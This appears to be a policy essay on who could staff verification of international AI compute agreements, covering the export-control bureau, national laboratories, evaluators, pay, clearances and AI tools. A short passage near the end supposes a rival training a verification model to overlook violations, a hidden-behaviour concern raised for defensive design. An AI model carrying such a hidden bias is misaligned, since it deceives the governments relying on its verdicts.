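The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips and investigates smuggling. Its officers at American embassies visit foreign buyers to check that controlled goods arrived and that nobody has diverted them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, about 88% of them by officers posted abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12 in June 2025, so each did about

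$$\frac{1{,}840 \times 0.88}{12} \approx 135$$

checks a year, or more than one every two working days. This is a rough figure, since the number of officers may have changed during the year. But at anything like that pace, an officer can confirm that a shipment arrived and has little time to count the chips in a large data centre. The checks also cover every kind of controlled goods.

The bureau has since expanded overseas. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The staffing example for an AI agreement had 50 data centres, each needing 24 person-visits a year, and an inspector could make 12. On those assumptions, 25 officials doing nothing else could cover about 12 of the 50 data centres, and 65 could cover about 32.

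The table below shows the bureau's size. The position counts for 2013 and 2024 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The staff losses come from an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which Transport Topics reprinted as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The 2026 request comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and the amount Congress approved comes from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The 2027 totals come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), and the other 2027 figures come from Kessler.

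| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Funded positions, 2013 | 403 |
| Funded positions, 2024 | 585, of which 52 were vacant |
| Fall in staff from 2024 to early 2026 | 101 people, or 19% |
| Budget for 2026 | $235 million (the bureau asked for $303 million) |
| Request for 2027 | $450 million and 1,077 positions |
| Enforcement positions | 299 in 2026; 669 requested |
| Extra engineers and technical experts requested for 2027 | 38 |

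Most of the growth before 2024 went to enforcement and to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. The unit that writes the rules and reviews licences, which needs engineers, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Nearly a fifth of its people then left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at the bureau for ten years or more. Someone familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those leaving were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked, but even if that is true, the government lost their experience.

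The bureau hoped to add 100 people by July 2026, so its headcount may have recovered, but most of the new money was for enforcement. The 2027 request would likewise add 370 enforcement positions but only 38 technical ones. The new technical staff would assess products for licences and testify in smuggling trials. A verifier would need a much higher share of engineers, especially to judge what chips are computing.

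The bureau does not seem to have worked out how many specialists it needs over the long term. GAO found that the last bureau-wide workforce plan dated from 2016. Officials could not confirm whether anyone had used the plan after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

Funding has been unstable too. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A year later the administration wanted to nearly double the budget. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Penalties reached $324 million in 2025, more than the entire 2026 budget, but they depend on a few large cases. One settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence,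 made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Lutnick's argument would also do little to justify funding verifiers, because confirming that a rival is complying with an agreement brings in no fines.

The bureau's main disadvantage for an agreement with China is its role in trade policy. In late September 2025 it tightened its rules on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, but the administration soon suspended the change as part of a trade truce with China. A government could likewise drop an awkward finding about AI chips to protect a trade deal. China would also have trouble trusting inspectors from an office whose job is to keep it from getting advanced chips.

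### Tracking chips abroad

Congress may soon give the bureau more of this work. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make companies either track the location of the AI chips they export or keep checking their stocks of them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the act was one of them and Scott's was the last approval needed to add them, though Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

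The draft allows three methods: facility inspections, company statements, and location pings, which are timed signals that put an upper limit on how far away a chip could be. Inspections need staff abroad, company statements need auditors who can spot a false one, and pings need engineers who can tell whether somebody has tampered with a chip.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, belongs to an industry association that called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the act, says that Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, a lawmaker with a technical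 background got a more useful answer in private than the industry gave the public. The government would depend less on such conversations if it had its own chip engineers.

On 30 November Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal reports that companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips will have to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This could give auditors useful data quickly. But someone independent of Nvidia would have to test how easily a customer could fool the software, and the software would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

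Another new rule comes closer to checking how people use chips. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. To enforce this, officials must find out who rents a data centre's chips and how much they use. That is useful practice for compute verification, although customer records would not show whether a job was training a new model.

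The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau, with writing this rule, but does not explain why. An office that enforces rules written by others needs regular contact with the people who know what the rules were meant to achieve.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

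The national laboratories have advantages over the bureau. They are free of many federal limits on pay and hiring, and they have scientists with security clearances, secure buildings and some of the world's largest supercomputers. They also have decades of experience building instruments for inspectors from other countries.

A laboratory could train verifiers on its own AI chips, much as Los Alamos trains nuclear inspectors on real plutonium. One team might hide a forbidden training run among permitted jobs, and another would try to find it from power readings and records. Because the instructors would know which job was forbidden, they could measure how often each method worked. The laboratory would need expensive chips, but it could run the exercise without an agreement with another country.

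The laboratories' AI work currently serves mostly other purposes. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which NIST joined in August (NIST, 2026). In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, lists the laboratories among the government's few centres of AI expertise. It describes such teams as typically small, overextended and lacking the range of specialists that a major crisis would require.

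The Genesis Mission also gives the laboratories a reason to want more computing power, which an agreement might limit. The laboratories had a similar conflict of interest over nuclear testing. The conflict would matter less in designing a power sensor than in advising a president on whether a limit was worth having.

Another problem is sharing information between agencies. The Energy Department already reviews export licences alongside the Defense and State departments, but GAO found that the bureau did not give these reviewers ready access to all the relevant records. A laboratory programme for AI would need a legal right to such data, including reports from chip-tracking software.

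### Three other employers

A dedicated inspection agency would have the advantage of doing only one job. The missile inspectorate of 1988 drew on the armed forces for its staff, but most data-centre technicians work for private companies, so an AI agency could not recruit as quickly. It would also have nothing to inspect until states reached an agreement.

Private evaluators could pay market salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit. This would stop AI companies from choosing lenient auditors, and auditors from softening reports to win repeat business. The problem is real where companies choose their own auditors, but the federation overlooks British and American government tests when it says that AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests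 by the companies or by vendors they choose.

Under the federation's plan, companies would choose whether to pay the fees that fund the system, and those with the most to hide might stay out. A government that wanted private evaluators to check compliance with a treaty would need to make the audits compulsory and pay for them itself. There is a precedent at the Votkinsk missile factory, where most of the American monitors worked for a contractor under a few government officers.

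An international inspectorate would be the most credible to both sides, and it could recruit more widely. The Institute for Law & AI points out that many AI experts in America are not US citizens and so cannot get security clearances. An international body could hire them, but states would probably show its inspectors less than they show their own cleared staff. It would also need another organization to train its staff and build its tools, as Los Alamos does for the IAEA.

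| Employer | Pay | Access to frontier models and chips | Clearances | Independence | If political interest falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory programme | Freer than federal scales | Own computers; models only if companies agree | Strong | Has its own interest in more computing power | Other research can keep staff employed |
| Dedicated inspection agency | Federal or military scales | Almost none before an agreement | Good, if staff come from government | One clear job, but answers to one government | Weak without new agreements |
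| Export-control bureau | Federal scales | Legal power over American chip exports; little access to models | Good | Closely tied to trade policy | The office survives, but its experts may leave |
| Accredited private evaluators | Market rates | Depends on companies unless law requires it | Mixed | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Commercial clients may keep some firms going |
| International inspectorate | Set by member states | Whatever the treaty grants | Depends on each state | Strongest | The treaty protects it, but members may pay late |

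These employers suit different jobs. The laboratories could develop tools and train people, and the export-control bureau could supply data on chip sales. A small inspection office could start by running exercises and grow if states signed an agreement. The nuclear system divides its work in a similar way, but its main weakness is the fragile links between offices, so an AI verification system would need to attend to those links from the start.

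### Pay and temporary staff

Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $195,000. Agencies can add an annual bonus of up to 25%, for a total of about $244,000, and total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. These figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The institute estimates that the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. The government's personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the ceiling. The institute wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on the flexible terms the Pentagon already has.

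The pay gap matters most for people who have trained large models. Other verifiers can be paid less. A permanent job in the Bureau of Industry and Security's export control officer division paid $143,913 to $187,093 in April 2026, according to the bureau's *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has also recruited well without matching company pay. A government could therefore offer special salaries to perhaps a few dozen specialists and pay field inspectors on normal scales.

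Fixed terms are another option. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, places groups of 1,000 technical fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so many people seem willing to try government work. But such short terms are a problem for verification because the highest clearances can take from six months to more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A two-year fellow who waited a year for clearance would have only one year left for secret work, and a one-year fellow might not be cleared until the posting was almost over.

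The government can also borrow people, but each method has a drawback. The institute examined three:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of a person on loan from a university or non-profit organisation. It excludes profit-making companies, which employ many of the people a verifier would want.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but these appointees cannot do work that regular employees already do.
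- Appointments under "Schedule A", an exception to normal hiring rules, allow a wider range of work but do not let the agency share the cost with the person's employer.

All three routinely take three to six months. The Pentagon has a separate exchange scheme that can take people from companies, and the America First Policy Institute wants to extend it across the government. Secondment suits tool design, since other engineers can test the result. Having someone on a company's payroll inspect that company's competitors would be riskier, and the UN inspectors in Iraq showed how much damage suspicion of divided loyalty can do.

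### A reserve for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear outside experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods in a crisis. They would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute argues that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people working at AI companies have the most current knowledge. The America First Policy Institute proposes a similar reserve, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon.

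The institute designed its reserve for events such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or the theft of a model, but it could also help with verification. If inspectors found a large block of unexplained chip-hours, the government might need 20 experts on training workloads for a month and then none for a year. Reservists would also keep up with new training methods through their normal jobs.

A reserve could not do the routine work. Its members would probably serve as special government employees, who can work at most 130 days a year, so it would take nearly two of them to replace one full-time inspector. The institute also warns that companies may refuse to release people in a crisis, when the companies need them most. A foreign government would have good reason to reject an inspector who was returning to a rival AI company the next week. The reserve would be more useful for analysing evidence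 at home than for inspecting abroad.

### Moving between companies and government

Britain's success with senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the best argument for hiring from AI companies. People who have trained large models can also tell when a company's explanation of a test result is implausible. Governments that banned such recruits would have to train people with much less experience.

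Evaluators may go easy on a past or future employer. The first director of the US institute later joined Anthropic, whose models the institute had arranged to test. There is no sign that this move, or the British appointments, changed any finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because neither government publishes figures on where its evaluators work after they leave, and outsiders would find it hard to spot a softened judgement.

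Owning shares in an AI company creates a more direct conflict of interest than hoping to work for one. Many AI specialists hold stock or options in their employers, and federal rules can require them to sell these holdings before they work on matters that affect the company. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that these rules serve a vital purpose but says they make short appointments unattractive. Someone might have to give up years of equity for a few months of public service, and restrictions on later work could last well beyond the appointment.

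Under an AI treaty, an American evaluator with shares in an American AI company would have a financial reason to clear that company, and might also gain by accusing China of a violation if the accusation ended an agreement that limited the company's growth. A sensible rule would let former company staff build tests and explain evidence, but keep anyone with shares or a recent job in the industry out of the final judgement on compliance. The government would still need some experienced people without such ties, which is an argument for training its own.

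### What AI could take over

AI systems can already do much of the technical work that verifiers would need done. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours at that rate, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

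An inspectorate could use AI models to write monitoring software, translate documents, compare chip sales with declarations and search records for gaps. People can check most of this work. For example, if a model flags 40,000 chip-hours as missing from a data centre's records, an analyst can check the same records.

Models have done worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is hardly distinguishable from guessing. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

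Choosing between research proposals is different from deciding whether a state has cheated, so this is indirect evidence. But both tasks require weighing incomplete evidence with no quick way to check the answer, and METR's strongest results are for tasks with checkable answers. For now, it seems reasonable to expect AI to reduce the number of routine analysts much more than the number of senior ones. That could cause trouble later, because junior analysts often learn judgement by doing routine work. A government that automated this work would have to fund another way for them to practise.

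A state would also have to decide whether to trust the other side's model. The rival might have trained it to overlook certain violations, which would be hard to rule out, and even a model trained in good faith might share its maker's blind spots. Publishing the weights would let both sides run the same model, but nobody can yet analyse a large model's weights well enough to prove that it has no hidden behaviour.

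The most practical solution is for each side to run its own model on the same evidence and require it to cite specific records, which human analysts could check if the models disagreed. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when each measured the same nuclear explosions with its own instruments. Their results differed, but they could discuss why. Governments would have much less to discuss if a rival's model gave only a verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant", and they would probably reject any verdict that went against them.

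### Hiring before an agreement

Hiring takes three to six months, and a high-level clearance takes at least another six if it starts only after hiring. A new specialist might therefore wait nine to 18 months to see secret evidence, not counting training. If talks on an AI framework took only a year, as the UN Secretary-General hopes, a government that started recruiting when they began could easily finish them without its own experts. It might then sign a promise that nobody could check, or reject one that was easier to check than it thought.

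The reply is that specialists without a mission leave. Inspectors who never inspect lose their skills, and AI specialists also have well-paid alternatives. An expert hired in 2027 might know little about whatever a treaty of 2032 limited. Suppose a government hired 40 specialists and a fifth left each year, about the recent rate among the export-control bureau's licensing and rule-making staff. After five years without replacements,

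$$40 \times 0.8^5 \approx 13$$

of them would remain. The bureau's losses also show that a mission is not enough to keep people, because its licensing staff had more work than they could handle.

This is a strong argument against hiring hundreds of inspectors now, but a weaker one against keeping a small team and replacing those who leave, which in this example would mean recruiting eight people a year. At the $350,000 per technical employee that IFP assumed for the US centre, a team of 40 would cost $14 million a year, about 3% of the export-control bureau's 2027 budget request.

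The team would also have work to do before any treaty. It could try to defeat Nvidia's tracking software, help enforce the rule on remote access to chips, and rehearse inspections at American data centres with the owners' consent. Some members could join the evaluators who already test Chinese models. The work should include more than export enforcement, because catching smugglers teaches people to build a case against a suspect, but an arms control inspector must also be able to show that a suspect has done nothing wrong.
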